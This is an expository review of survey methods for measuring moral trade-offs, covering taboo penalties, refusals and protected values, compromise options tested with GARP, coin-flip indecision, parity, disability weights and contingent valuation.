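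Here taboo(A) is 1 if policy A has more deaths and a lower premium than the other policy, and 0 otherwise. The penalty *τ* should be negative, and its size does not depend on how many people die. A policy with fewer deaths and a higher premium gets no penalty, because paying more to save lives is not taboo.

The researchers tested the model in July 2023 on 708 people in the Netherlands, who each made 14 choices between health insurance policies. They estimated one penalty for policies that cut premiums below their current level while deaths rose, and another for policies under which deaths and premiums both rose, but premiums rose less than under the alternative.

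| | Ordinary weighted sum | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 more deaths | −0.0399 | −0.0268 |
| €1 more in monthly premium | −0.0202 | −0.0467 |
| Penalty when premiums fall | – | −0.9458 |
| Penalty when premiums rise by less | – | −0.4308 |
| Implied payment to prevent 1,000 deaths | €1.98 a month | €0.57 a month |

Suppose policy A cuts the monthly premium by €5 and leads to 5,000 more deaths, while policy B raises it by €15 and prevents 10,000 deaths. With the weights from the right-hand column but without the penalty, A scores 0.10 and B scores −0.43, so the model predicts that 63% of people would choose A. The penalty lowers A's score to −0.85 and the predicted share to 40%.

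With a penalty, the exchange rate between deaths and money depends on the number of deaths, because most of the compensation is for making the trade at all. To accept 5,000 more deaths, the average respondent would need a premium cut of about €23 a month, or €4.60 per 1,000 deaths. For 20,000 more deaths, the cut would be about €32, or €1.60 per 1,000.

The researchers interpret the penalty as moral discomfort, but it may have another cause. They avoided pairs in which one policy was better on both counts, so the policy with more deaths was normally cheaper. The penalty therefore works much like a fixed bonus for the policy with fewer deaths. Respondents who often chose that policy without weighing the numbers would produce the same result, even if they felt no discomfort. The model with the penalty fitted the existing choices significantly better than the ordinary weighted sum, but the researchers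 did not test whether it predicts new choices better.

Respondents also differed widely around these averages. When the researchers divided them into three groups by preference, the group most averse to deaths, about 31% of the sample, would pay €38 a month to avoid a taboo trade-off that cut premiums. The most cost-conscious group, about 17%, would pay €7. The researchers had decided to set any significantly positive penalty to zero, because it would contradict their theory. This makes the groups easier to interpret but hides evidence against the theory.

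In a second experiment, 691 people chose between policies for repairing donated organs, and on average they showed no penalty. Only one of four groups (16% of the sample) showed a penalty, and the evidence for it was weak. People in this group responded to deaths but not reliably to premiums. Dividing the weight they gave deaths by the weight they gave premiums produced an estimate of *minus* €7 a month for saving 100 lives, with a margin of error that included zero. Calculating an exchange rate can give results like this when people may not be trading money for lives.

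### Two ways to read a refusal

A refusal to trade may express an absolute moral constraint. Tetlock and colleagues argue that some commitments require people to reject certain comparisons. On their view, someone who puts a price on a friendship has already failed as a friend, so asking a respondent to try harder to name one would miss the point. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson similarly objected in 1993 that cost-benefit analysis leaves out the distinction between higher and lower goods. On this reading, the refusal is the respondent's answer, and an analyst who turns it into a number records something the respondent did not say.

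Alternatively, the respondent may have overstated a strong preference. People who say that no amount of money is worth a life still accept a small risk of being killed when they cross the street to collect a cheque. The respondent may have been thinking of a large and certain loss, or not have thought of a benefit such as a cure for malaria.

Baron and Leshner's results on small risks seem to favour the second reading, but they do not rule out the first. If a protected value is a rule about actions, it may forbid deliberately killing someone without forbidding every action that carries a tiny risk of death. A person who accepts the risk may still have a constraint, but a narrower one than their first answer suggested. The results are stronger evidence against the stated constraints of people who said explicitly that they would allow no chance of harm. Both kinds of refusal probably occur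 in most surveys, and researchers cannot tell them apart from the first answer alone.

### Recording refusals

The analyst therefore needs to follow up by asking whether any benefit would be enough, whether a small risk would be acceptable, and whether the respondent objects to the trade or only finds it hard to judge. The thesis *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* distinguishes being unwilling to trade from being unable to, and places protected values in the first category. People who say they can't compare two health risks often judge them consistently anyway, so they may need only a clearer question.

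Lichtenstein and colleagues used a similar check when people left a money question blank. They counted the blank as a protest only if the respondent also agreed that it was wrong to put a dollar value on the proposal, or that nobody could pay them enough to approve it. Other respondents who left the question blank might just not have known what to write.

If the respondent still refuses after the follow-up questions, the analyst should record the refusal as a constraint and note which action it forbids, for the sake of which goods, and at what level of risk. A model can then remove the options that break the constraint before adding up scores for the rest. If the respondent names a benefit that would be enough, the analyst should record a strong preference and estimate its weight, or report a lower bound if the survey never offered enough to find the limit.

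Baron and Leshner suggest measuring trade-offs with small amounts and extrapolating to larger ones. This could produce large errors if people also attach a fixed penalty to the act of trading. In the insurance example, scaling up from 5,000 deaths to 20,000 would put the required premium cut at about €92 a month, nearly three times the figure from the model with penalties. Analysts who use this method should test at least two amounts that are far apart.

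Dropping refusals leaves only people who are willing to trade. In Lichtenstein and colleagues' first experiment, 46% of responses to the potentially taboo proposals were protests, compared with 12% for the neutral ones. An analyst who discarded the protests would have lost the strongest opposition and reported a price based on the people who objected least.

Replacing each refusal with a very large number is no better, because the average then depends almost entirely on a number the analyst made up. Suppose 99 people would accept $100 for some loss and one person refuses any sum. Coding the refusal as $1 million gives an average of about $10,100, while coding it as $1 billion gives about $10 million. An infinite value would make the average infinite, whatever the other 99 people said.

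A large finite weight also misrepresents the person who refused. If an analyst gives "never take organs without consent" a weight equal to 1,000 lives, the model will score the theft as better than not stealing when it saves 1,001. It will also score a one-in-a-million risk of the theft as worth taking to save a single life, though the respondent agreed to neither trade. The same problem arises in a fitted Bradley-Terry model. When someone chooses the sacred option every time, a larger weight always fits their answers slightly better, so there is no best finite estimate, and the number the software returns depends on its settings.

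Large sums are poor measures of price even when respondents write them down themselves. Some participants in a study by Lichtenstein and colleagues demanded up to $10 billion. Those who named sums of eight or more digits disapproved of the proposals more than those who named five-digit sums, so the figures mainly reflect how strongly people objected.

For public decisions, an analyst can often avoid assigning a number to a refusal by reporting how many people would accept the trade at each price. Someone who always refuses then counts as a "no" at every price, with the same influence as anyone else. The analyst can also use the median, which remains meaningful as long as fewer than half of the respondents refuse. Neither method resolves cases where every option breaks somebody's constraint, as when one liver could save either of two boys.

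## Conflict, compromise and the option not to choose

Many conflicts have intermediate solutions, although some do not, such as deciding which of two patients receives a single kidney. People can also settle a conflict by drawing lots or by adopting a rule that covers every case. Surveys often leave these answers out. A respondent who would have given one of them must then pick an option they think is wrong, and may pick a different one next time. Some inconsistency could therefore come from the answers offered rather than from the respondents' values.

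### Answers between the extremes

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, wrote a dilemma that allows compromise. Countries A and B have been at war for years, and A is certain to win. A can bomb B's civilians, which would make B surrender sooner, or fight only B's army, which would kill more soldiers on both sides. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if A drops no bombs, and almost none will die if A kills 4 million civilians. Participants chose the option that felt morally right from the two extremes and three combinations in between.

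The 21 versions of the dilemma varied the number of soldiers at risk and how many of them each civilian death would save (from 1.17 to 7). Each participant answered all 21 twice, once in each of two conditions. In the baseline condition, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Of the 1,745 US adults who took part, 71% chose an intermediate answer at least once. In each condition, those who compromised did so in 58% of the versions that allowed it, which is far too often for accidental clicks to be the explanation.

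The researchers fitted a formula to the average answers. If *c* is the number of civilians spared and *s* the number of soldiers saved, both in millions, the baseline formula is approximately:

rightness = √(0.61*c*) + √(0.39*s*)

The numbers 0.61 and 0.39 are the weights of civilians and soldiers. When the soldiers had volunteered, the weight of civilians rose to 0.80, and when the civilians had supported the war, it fell to 0.49. Because of the square roots, each further million lives in a group adds less than the million before, which favours saving some of both. For the version described above, the formula gives these scores:

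| Civilians spared | Soldiers saved | Rightness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 0 | 1.56 |
| 3 million | 1 million | 1.98 |
| 2 million | 3 million | 2.19 |
| 1 million | 4 million | 2.03 |
| 0 | 6 million | 1.53 |

Someone with these values clearly prefers to spare half the civilians. If a survey offered only the two extremes, that person would find them nearly tied, at 1.56 and 1.53, and might well change their answer if asked again. The formula describes an average, so it doesn't show how many participants were in this position, but it shows how a forced choice can make someone with a definite view look undecided.

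### Testing whether compromises are consistent

Repeating a question tests whether a person gives the same answer again. Economists use the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) to test whether answers to different questions are consistent with each other. When someone chooses an option, they reveal that they consider it at least as good as every other available option, and strictly better than anything plainly worse than an available option. Under GARP, if a person's choices reveal, directly or through a chain of choices, that *x* is at least as good as *y*, then no choice may reveal that *y* is strictly better than *x*.

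Two of the war scenarios can illustrate a violation. Each pair below gives the millions of civilians spared, then the millions of soldiers saved:

| | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Each civilian death saves 2 soldiers | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| Each civilian death saves 3.5 soldiers | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) | (1, 3) |

Writing ≽ for "at least as good as" and ≻ for "better than", these choices imply:

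(0, 6) ≽ (1, 4) ≻ (1, 3) ≽ (0, 7) ≻ (0, 6)

The two ≽ signs come from the choices, and the two ≻ signs from the assumption that saving more people is better. The chain ends where it began, so (0, 6) would have to be better than itself. This person sacrificed every civilian when each death saved two soldiers, but not when each death saved more than two.

A person could commit up to 152 violations over the 21 scenarios. The table compares participants in the baseline condition with simulated respondents:

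| Respondents | Never violated GARP | Median violations |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 0 |
| Participants who switched between the extremes without compromising | 53% | 0 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 61 |
| Simulated: each answer drawn from what participants chose in that scenario | about 0% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent except for one random mistake | 39% | 1 |

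In the other two conditions, 77% and 78% of participants never violated GARP. These totals overstate how consistent people were, because anyone who gives the same extreme answer every time passes automatically. The rates among participants who compromised are more informative, and ranged from 58% to 64% across the three conditions. The simulated respondents with a median of 45 violations are also a weak comparison, because their answers mix the values of many different people. Participants who compromised also did better than simulated respondents who made a single mistake, which is stronger evidence of consistency.

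Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people have an unconscious system that weighs moral values and finds the best available option. They argue that nobody could avoid GARP violations by deliberate reasoning, because they would have to track up to 435 comparisons, and that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises. But someone who followed the simple rule of always sparing half the civilians and saving half the soldiers would never violate GARP, apart from effects of rounding, because the midpoint maximises *c* × *s*. The average participant didn't follow this rule, since they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. Some individuals may have, and passing the test doesn't show which method a person used.

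### Greene's objection

The researchers argued that their results refute Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. In 2012, Fiery Cushman and Greene had suggested that the emotional reaction against harming someone works like an alarm, an absolute demand that people cannot weigh against other values. If so, people would choose only the extremes in the war dilemma, since every compromise kills civilians.

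In a 2023 letter to *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the study, Greene objected that his theory does not rule out compromises. He cited his earlier work with Amitai Shenhav, in which they proposed that people integrate their emotional reactions with their assessment of the consequences. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that Greene and Shenhav had asked only about extreme actions and had not said which compromise a person would choose. They added that Greene had not addressed their main finding, that the compromises were consistent with one another.

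The results count against the idea of an absolute demand, at least for most participants in this dilemma. But the reply's claim that no version of the theory can explain consistent compromises is too strong, because a version in which people settle on a middle position could. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), a commentary on a different critique, Greene accepts that the theory needs revision but maintains that studies of brain lesions support two distinct processes.

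All 21 scenarios tell the same story with different numbers, and participants finished in about 15 minutes. The study therefore shows that people can apply one set of priorities consistently within a sitting, but not that they would apply the same priorities a week later or in a dilemma about kidneys. Offering several intermediate options may also make people more likely to choose one. The study doesn't measure how much inconsistency forced choices cause, because no group answered all the scenarios with only the extreme options. Participants who chose to switch between the extremes were almost as consistent as those who compromised.

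### When respondents can ask for equal treatment

The Moral Machine website forced people to choose on a much larger scale, collecting about 40 million decisions from over two million people. Visitors saw a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone and chose which of two groups it should spare. The groups differed in several ways at once, such as age, sex, social status and size. The researchers estimated how much each difference affected the choices and found, for example, that people preferred to save the young over the old and women over men.

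Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the format had created some of these preferences. They asked 2,352 people in the US and Britain how cars should be programmed, with each question about one difference between the people at risk. When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When another group could also answer that the car should treat men and women equally, 97.9% chose that answer. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

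The Moral Machine researchers point out in Awad, Dsouza and colleagues' *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the first two answers mentioned killing and the third did not, which made the third more attractive. In a second study with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray had reworded the third answer to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. But 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender, and 84.7% status. A small majority (53.1%) now preferred to spare law-abiding people.

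Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from visitors who had finished the dilemmas and then used sliders to state how much each difference should matter. Among 585,531 people, the midpoint, which meant equal treatment, was the most common position for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age, lawfulness, the number of lives, or humans against animals. The sliders clearly contradicted the dilemmas only on social status, because visitors had favoured people of high status in the dilemmas.

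Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own earlier choices, which may have nudged people towards answers that matched those choices. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted only sliders that people had moved, but a person who moves a slider may still stop near where it started. In both teams' results, most people wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status, but the results differed on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and elderly people treated equally, whereas most slider users favoured the young.

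Awad and colleagues argue that people who wanted a self-driving car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, because the groups always differed in at least two ways. This is a fair defence of the Moral Machine, but it doesn't apply to a survey whose options differ in only one way. If the options differ only in gender, someone who thinks gender should not matter has no basis for choosing.

"Equal" can also mean several things, as Paulo and Bigman point out in a later paper that proposes impartiality instead. A car that ignores age and a car that draws lots between two groups both treat people equally in some sense, but they would not always save the same people.

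### Priorities about the whole rule

A request for equal treatment is about how the car should behave in general. Flanigan and Si model people as having several such priorities. Each priority ranks decision rules, which specify what to do in every possible case. One priority might rank rules by how many lives they save, and another by how often they protect the person's family. Each priority has a weight, but the model does not assume that the person can always combine them into a single ranking.

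Some priorities make sense case by case. A rule that always saves the larger group does so whatever happens elsewhere. Proportionality is different. Suppose that 55% of the patients waiting for a kidney live in the north of a region and 45% in the south, and a respondent wants the two areas to receive kidneys in those proportions. Only two kidneys are available. Following Flanigan and Si, we can score each rule by squaring the gap between each area's actual and ideal share, adding the squares, and putting a minus sign in front:

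| First kidney | Second kidney | Score for proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| North | North | −0.405 |
| North | South | −0.005 |
| South | North | −0.005 |
| South | South | −0.605 |

The best rules give one kidney to each area. Suppose a survey asks about each kidney separately, without saying where the other will go. If one goes south, sending the other north improves the score by 0.600. If one goes north, sending the other south improves it by 0.400. A respondent who gives both possibilities equal weight will therefore lean north for each kidney. A developer who fits a model to these answers will conclude that the respondent wants both kidneys to go north, and asking the same questions more often will only make the developer more confident of this. Sending both north scores −0.405, when −0.005 was possible.

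If the ideal shares were equal, the two possibilities would cancel exactly. Flanigan and Si prove that in such situations, comparisons of single cases contain no information about how much the person cares about the priority. In one of their examples, a person cares almost entirely about spreading benefits evenly but slightly favours their family. The person's answers reveal only the preference for family, so the system learns to give everything to the family.

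These results depend on how people fill in what the question leaves out. A respondent might assume that other kidneys will go where they go now, or refuse to answer without knowing where they will go. Designers can avoid this guesswork by stating where the other kidneys went, or by asking people to compare complete sets of allocations.

### Choosing to flip a coin

Some surveys let respondents decline to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed two groups the same 15 pairs of kidney patients. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could either pick one or answer "flip a coin".

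Survey designers usually interpret a coin-flip answer in one of two ways. They either discard it, assuming the remaining answers are representative, or count it as half a vote for each patient, assuming the respondent considers them equal. Across the 15 pairs, the more popular patient received 83% of the votes in the group that had to choose. In the group that could opt for a coin flip, the figure was 89% with the coin flips discarded and 77% with them split. The researchers rejected both interpretations, but they treated each person's 15 answers as independent in their test, which overstates the strength of the evidence.

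For one pair of patients, when people could flip a coin, 35 of 62 did, 22 chose one patient and 5 chose the other. When people had to choose, 54 of 60 picked the more popular patient. If the coin flippers had seen a tie, they should have split evenly when forced to choose, giving that patient about 64% of the votes, not 90%. Most of them apparently leaned towards one patient but did not think the difference should decide who got the kidney. McElfresh and colleagues saw this repeatedly in their surveys when two patients differed by only one drink. Most people wanted to flip a coin, but if they had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker.

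To model such answers, the researchers extended the Bradley-Terry formula to three responses. Each response gets a score, and its probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. In the simplest version, if *d* is how much better patient A is than patient B:

score(choose A) = *d*, score(choose B) = −*d*, score(flip a coin) = *λ*

Here *λ* is a threshold that differs from person to person. With invented values of 1 for both *d* and *λ*, the respondent chooses A 47% of the time, B 6% of the time and the coin 47% of the time. If the coin is unavailable and the ratio of A to B choices stays the same, they choose A 88% of the time. So a person may often choose the coin even when they have a fairly dependable preference.

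In other versions, a respondent might flip a coin because both patients have strong claims, because neither does, or because neither is better on every feature. The researchers tested these versions in a second survey, in which each person saw 40 random pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. They fitted the models to half of each person's answers and checked the predictions on the rest.

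Among the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once, the small-difference model fitted best for 29, the strong-claims model for 22 and the ordinary weighted sum for only 5. A neural network fitted best for 30, but for the typical person it predicted new answers worse than a baseline that ignored the patients' features. People therefore seem to flip coins for different reasons, although 20 answers per person are too few to be confident of any one person's reason.

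The conflict model was not the best fit for any participant. This is weak evidence against conflict as a cause of indecision, because the model defines conflict very broadly. It predicts a coin flip unless one patient is sufficiently better on all three features, so even a slight disadvantage in drinking would conflict with a large advantage in age.

The answer "flip a coin" is also ambiguous. Someone who gives it because they consider a lottery the fairest procedure has made a decision, while others may want to avoid responsibility for the outcome. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared people with language models on such choices under several definitions of indecision. The models rarely expressed indecision under any of them, though the wording made a difference for some, such as Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0. A developer who used these models in place of human respondents would miss much of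 people's hesitation.

### Telling conflict from indifference

Flanigan and Si separate two kinds of indecision by adding up the reasons for each option separately. They give the example of a trolley that will hit either the respondent's mother or 1,000 strangers, and contrast it with one that will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. With invented numbers for the strength of the reasons:

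| Choice | Reasons for the first option | Reasons for the second | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare mother or 1,000 strangers | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Spare plastic bag or sandwich | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the last column. In Flanigan and Si's model, a person is indifferent when the total is below one threshold. They are in conflict when the total is high enough but the difference, as a fraction of the total, is below a second threshold. If both thresholds are 0.25, the person is indifferent in the choice about the sandwich. They are in conflict in the choice about the mother, because the difference of 0.05 is less than a quarter of the total of 0.85.

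Conflict seems common in interviews about kidney allocation. Flanigan and Si reexamined the 20 transcripts from *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* for signs of indecision, such as participants saying a choice was difficult or going back and forth in their reasoning. Eighteen transcripts had at least one sign, and eight had signs in two or more of the three comparisons. The count includes mild signs such as hedging, and the interviewers had picked comparisons likely to be hard, so the rate in an ordinary survey would probably be lower.

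The researchers then simulated what happens when undecided people have to answer. They created 40 respondents with random weights on five features. Software estimated those weights from forced comparisons, assuming the Bradley-Terry model was correct, and used them to choose one recipient from five candidates. The simulated respondents followed that model except when they were undecided. The losses below are percentages of the range between the best and worst available choices:

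| How respondents answered when undecided | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Chose at random | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The software usually made good choices even though its estimates of the weights were off by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. A developer who only needs acceptable decisions on average may therefore be able to use forced answers. They are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to report the weights, or for a patient whose case is the worst one. When respondents fell back on their most important feature, the estimates overstated its importance in 38 of the 40 runs.

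In another set of simulations, respondents could report that they were undecided, and the software used those answers to estimate their weights. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights fell below 0.05, out of a possible 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions the error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced answers that followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Discarding the undecided answers was worse than either, with an error of 0.34. An undecided answer is useful because it shows that the reasons on the two sides are nearly balanced or weak, which rules out many possible weights. Having respondents say which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference to the speed of learning.

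These gains are probably larger than a real survey would achieve. The simulated respondents knew when they were undecided and reported it with little error, whereas real people might use the option to avoid thinking. The software also picked its questions to take advantage of the extra answers. When the thresholds were so high that respondents were undecided most of the time, perfectly behaved forced answers worked better. Even if a general "undecided" button is enough for estimating weights, the difference between indifference and conflict still matters for how a system should act, because people who are indifferent will accept either outcome, while people in conflict may regret both.

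### On a par, or merely unsure

In all of these models, a person is undecided because the reasons are evenly matched, weak or hard to combine. The philosopher Ruth Chang proposes another explanation in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). She argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good, and she calls such options "on a par". McElfresh and colleagues use her term for differences too small to support a preference, but on Chang's account, options on a par can differ greatly.

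A small improvement to one option can test whether two options are equal. Suppose a respondent thinks that neither of two kidney patients has the better claim. Patient A would gain 20 years of life and has no dependents, while patient B would gain 10 years and has two. The respondent agrees that gaining an extra month would strengthen A's claim. If the two claims had been exactly equal, the extra month would give A the better claim. But many people would still not say that A has the better claim. If they are right, the original claims were not equal.

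This leaves the possibility that A and B cannot be compared at all, which Chang rejects. A patient like A who would gain only a week of life clearly has a weaker claim than B. That gain can be increased a little at a time until it reaches 20 years. Chang argues that no single small step could turn two comparable claims into incomparable ones, so A and B must be comparable too. Critics object that the same reasoning would prove that a heap of sand remains a heap even as it is removed grain by grain.

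The main rival explanation is that the respondent is merely uncertain. By the respondent's own values, either one patient has the better claim or the two are exactly equal, but the respondent can't tell which. They may be unsure whether a dependent is worth four years of life or six, and an extra month does not resolve that. On this view, there is no need for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

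Repeated choices could show that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong here, but not which explanation is right. The model gives each patient a single score, so if A and B are tied, an improved A should beat B exactly as often as it beats the original A. People would probably prefer the improved A to the original nearly every time, since it has no disadvantages, but remain torn between the improved A and B. Both explanations predict this pattern, as does a model in which a person's weights vary from one question to the next.

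To tell uncertainty from parity, investigators would need to measure how much an option must improve before the respondent makes up their mind, then measure again after giving the respondent relevant facts and time to think. If the respondent was uncertain, the required improvement should usually shrink. If the options are on a par, it should stay about the same, even for someone who knows everything relevant about the patients. Investigators could also offer a chance to postpone the decision and learn more, which has value to a person who thinks there is a right answer to find. Finally, they could replace "flip a coin" with two answers, "one has the better claim but I can't tell which" and "neither has the better claim".

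None of these tests would be conclusive, because some uncertainty may remain however long a person thinks, and new facts can change what a person values as well as what they know. But the results would affect what a hospital should do next. If respondents are uncertain, better information could produce a ranking that they would endorse. If the patients are on a par, asking more questions will not reveal a ranking, and the hospital will need another way to justify its choice, such as a lottery.

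## Which kinds of value give consistent answers

Most of the evidence on stability so far comes from questions about kidney patients and runaway trolleys. Researchers have asked far more people about illness, wild places, politics and personal values. The published figures can't be used to rank these domains by how consistent the answers are, because each field measures something different. Health researchers mainly report whether countries agree. Environmental economists test whether people offer more money for more of a good. Political scientists interview the same people again years later.

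A good result on one measure of consistency is weak evidence of a good result on the others. If someone says every year that they would pay $50 to protect one lake and $50 to protect ten, their answers are stable over time but insensitive to quantity. People in two countries can give nearly the same answers on average even if each person changes a quarter of their answers from one day to the next.

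### Health states

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury worldwide. It multiplies the years people live with a condition by a disability weight, then adds the years lost to early death. The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death, so ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 count as two lost years.

In 1996, a small group of health professionals set the weights, partly using person trade-offs. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* explains that these compare the value of extending the lives of healthy people and of people with a disabling condition. Suppose an expert thinks that an extra year for 1,000 healthy people is worth as much as an extra year for 1,250 blind people. Each blind person's year then counts as 1,000 / 1,250 = 0.8 of a healthy year, so blindness gets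 a weight of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

Critics objected to the ethics of this question and to the choice of experts. According to *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, the experts came mostly from rich countries, judged 22 conditions and placed the rest by analogy. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, note that critics also doubted the question's reliability and validity, and that it is so hard that researchers can't use it with the general public, some of whom have trouble with numbers.

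For the 2010 revision, Salomon, Vos and colleagues switched to pairwise comparisons (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, 2012). Respondents read short descriptions of two people and said which one was healthier. The researchers surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online. They used a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model to fit scores for each survey separately and for all the answers together. Each survey's scores correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled scores, except in Bangladesh (0.75).

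Some of that agreement is built in, because the pooled scores include each survey's own answers. A comparison between two separate surveys is more convincing. Scores from online respondents, 93% of whom had higher education, correlated at 0.89 with scores from Tanzania, where 35% of respondents had no schooling. This is high agreement between group averages.

But the researchers had changed the question as well as the format. Nobody loses anything when a respondent says that one person is healthier than another, so the new question is not a dilemma. Salomon and colleagues deliberately asked about health rather than welfare, which they expected to depend more on local circumstances. They suggest this choice partly explains why the weight for blindness fell from 0.60 to 0.20. The household surveys didn't ask respondents to weigh illness against death, so they can't show whether people in different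 countries agree about that trade-off.

#### Stable averages from unstable answers

Later surveys also tested whether individuals repeat their answers. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) surveyed people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. About 7% of respondents saw their first pair of people again as their fifteenth. They made the same choice 75% of the time when the two people appeared in the same order and 73% when the order was reversed. Haagsma and Charalampous got almost the same figures (74% and 73%) from 3,994 Dutch people. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* (Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) found that 78% of repeated answers in Japan matched.

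These percentages mean that people were roughly as stable about health states as about controversial kidney choices. The stability of 86% to 88% for the kidney choices is a different measure, and someone who is 86% stable gives the same answer twice only about 76% of the time. Answers about health states should have been more stable, since the surveys repeated the question within minutes and used randomly chosen pairs, many of which should have been easy. Some of the inconsistency may come from members of online panels answering carelessly.

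Even so, the scores from any two of the four European countries correlated at between 0.86 and 0.94. When thousands of people answer, their random changes of mind mostly cancel out. The conditions also vary widely in severity. Almost any method will rank severe multiple sclerosis far above mild anaemia, and a few dozen such obvious differences are enough to produce a high correlation.

Two sets of weights can also correlate highly and still differ widely on particular conditions. The Dutch and European weights correlate at 0.94, yet for 76 of the 140 conditions in both surveys, the Dutch weight fell outside the European margin of error. In Japan, 55 of 226 weights differed from the global ones by more than a factor of two. Dialysis for kidney failure, for example, has a weight of 0.28 in Japan and 0.57 globally. Some of these differences may be cultural, but others look like flaws in the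 survey. For instance, the Japanese weight for a moderate infection (0.42) is higher than the one for a severe infection (0.24).

Small changes to a description can affect answers more than nationality does. In the 2010 weights, complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.033. Researchers then added social isolation to the descriptions of more severe hearing loss, and the 2013 weight was 0.215. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* reports a weight of 0.669, though a different statistical method may account for part of that gap.

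#### When death enters the comparison

Pairwise comparisons rank conditions but don't show how far each one is from death. To estimate that distance, researchers asked some people which of two health programmes had produced the greater benefit. One had prevented 1,000 people from getting a rapidly fatal illness. The other had prevented between 1,500 and 10,000 people from getting a lifelong condition that does not kill.

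In the European survey, raising the larger number from 1,500 to 10,000 increased the share who chose the second programme by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 among the most educated. The severity of the condition made little difference either. In Japan, about half of respondents chose each programme whatever the condition. Both teams used results from the 2010 study instead of these answers to place their weights between 0 and 1. The Dutch researchers also took their scale from earlier global weights. The surveys therefore provide independent evidence about which conditions are worse than others, but not about how bad any of them is compared with death.

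This matters because the global study still uses the weights to add up illness and death. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* reports that researchers applied them the same way in every location for the study's 2021 edition.

### Public and environmental goods

In contingent valuation, researchers ask people what they would pay for a change they can't buy in a shop, such as cleaner air or the protection of a species. Governments use the answers in cost-benefit analysis, and US courts have accepted them as evidence of damage from pollution. The main dispute is about how much the answers depend on quantity. If people value wilderness, they should usually be willing to pay more to protect more of it.

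The amount people say they would pay often barely rises with the size of the benefit. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, describes a study in which people said they would pay only about 20% more for a car safety device that lowered the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that lowered it by 4 in 100,000. If the smaller reduction is worth $100 and the larger $120, then each reduction of 1 in 100,000 is worth $25 in the first case and $10 in the second. An analyst who wants to value a reduction of 8 in 100,000 has no obvious rate to use.

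People could reasonably offer little extra for a larger amount if the first portion satisfies most of their desire for the good. Peter Diamond, Jerry Hausman and Gregory Leonard tested this with federally protected wilderness areas. One group said what they would pay to prevent logging in a single area, and another what they would pay to prevent it in three. The second group offered little or nothing more. But when other respondents read that one or two areas were already safe, they offered as much for the next area as people had offered for the first. To see why this is inconsistent, take $30 as an invented price for each area:

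value of all three = value of the first + value of the second, given the first + value of the third, given the first two = $30 + $30 + $30 = $90

People asked about all three areas together would offer only a little over $30. They can't have thought that one area was enough, or the later ones would have been worth less to them.

Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues suggested that people's answers reflect the satisfaction they would get from contributing to a good cause. Baron reports some evidence against this. Respondents who only rated how important an improvement was, with no payment involved, still gave little weight to its size. Moral satisfaction is also unlikely to explain the result for safer cars, since buying one benefits the buyer too. Both findings fit a simpler account, in which people judge how important the type of good is and express that judgment in dollars.

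#### The defenders' reply

OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, a guide for government analysts, cites contrary evidence from a review by the economist Richard Carson. He looked at studies that asked different groups about different amounts of a good. In 31 of them, people offered significantly more for the larger amount, and in 4 they did not. Defenders of the method blame most such failures on descriptions too vague for respondents to notice the difference in amount.

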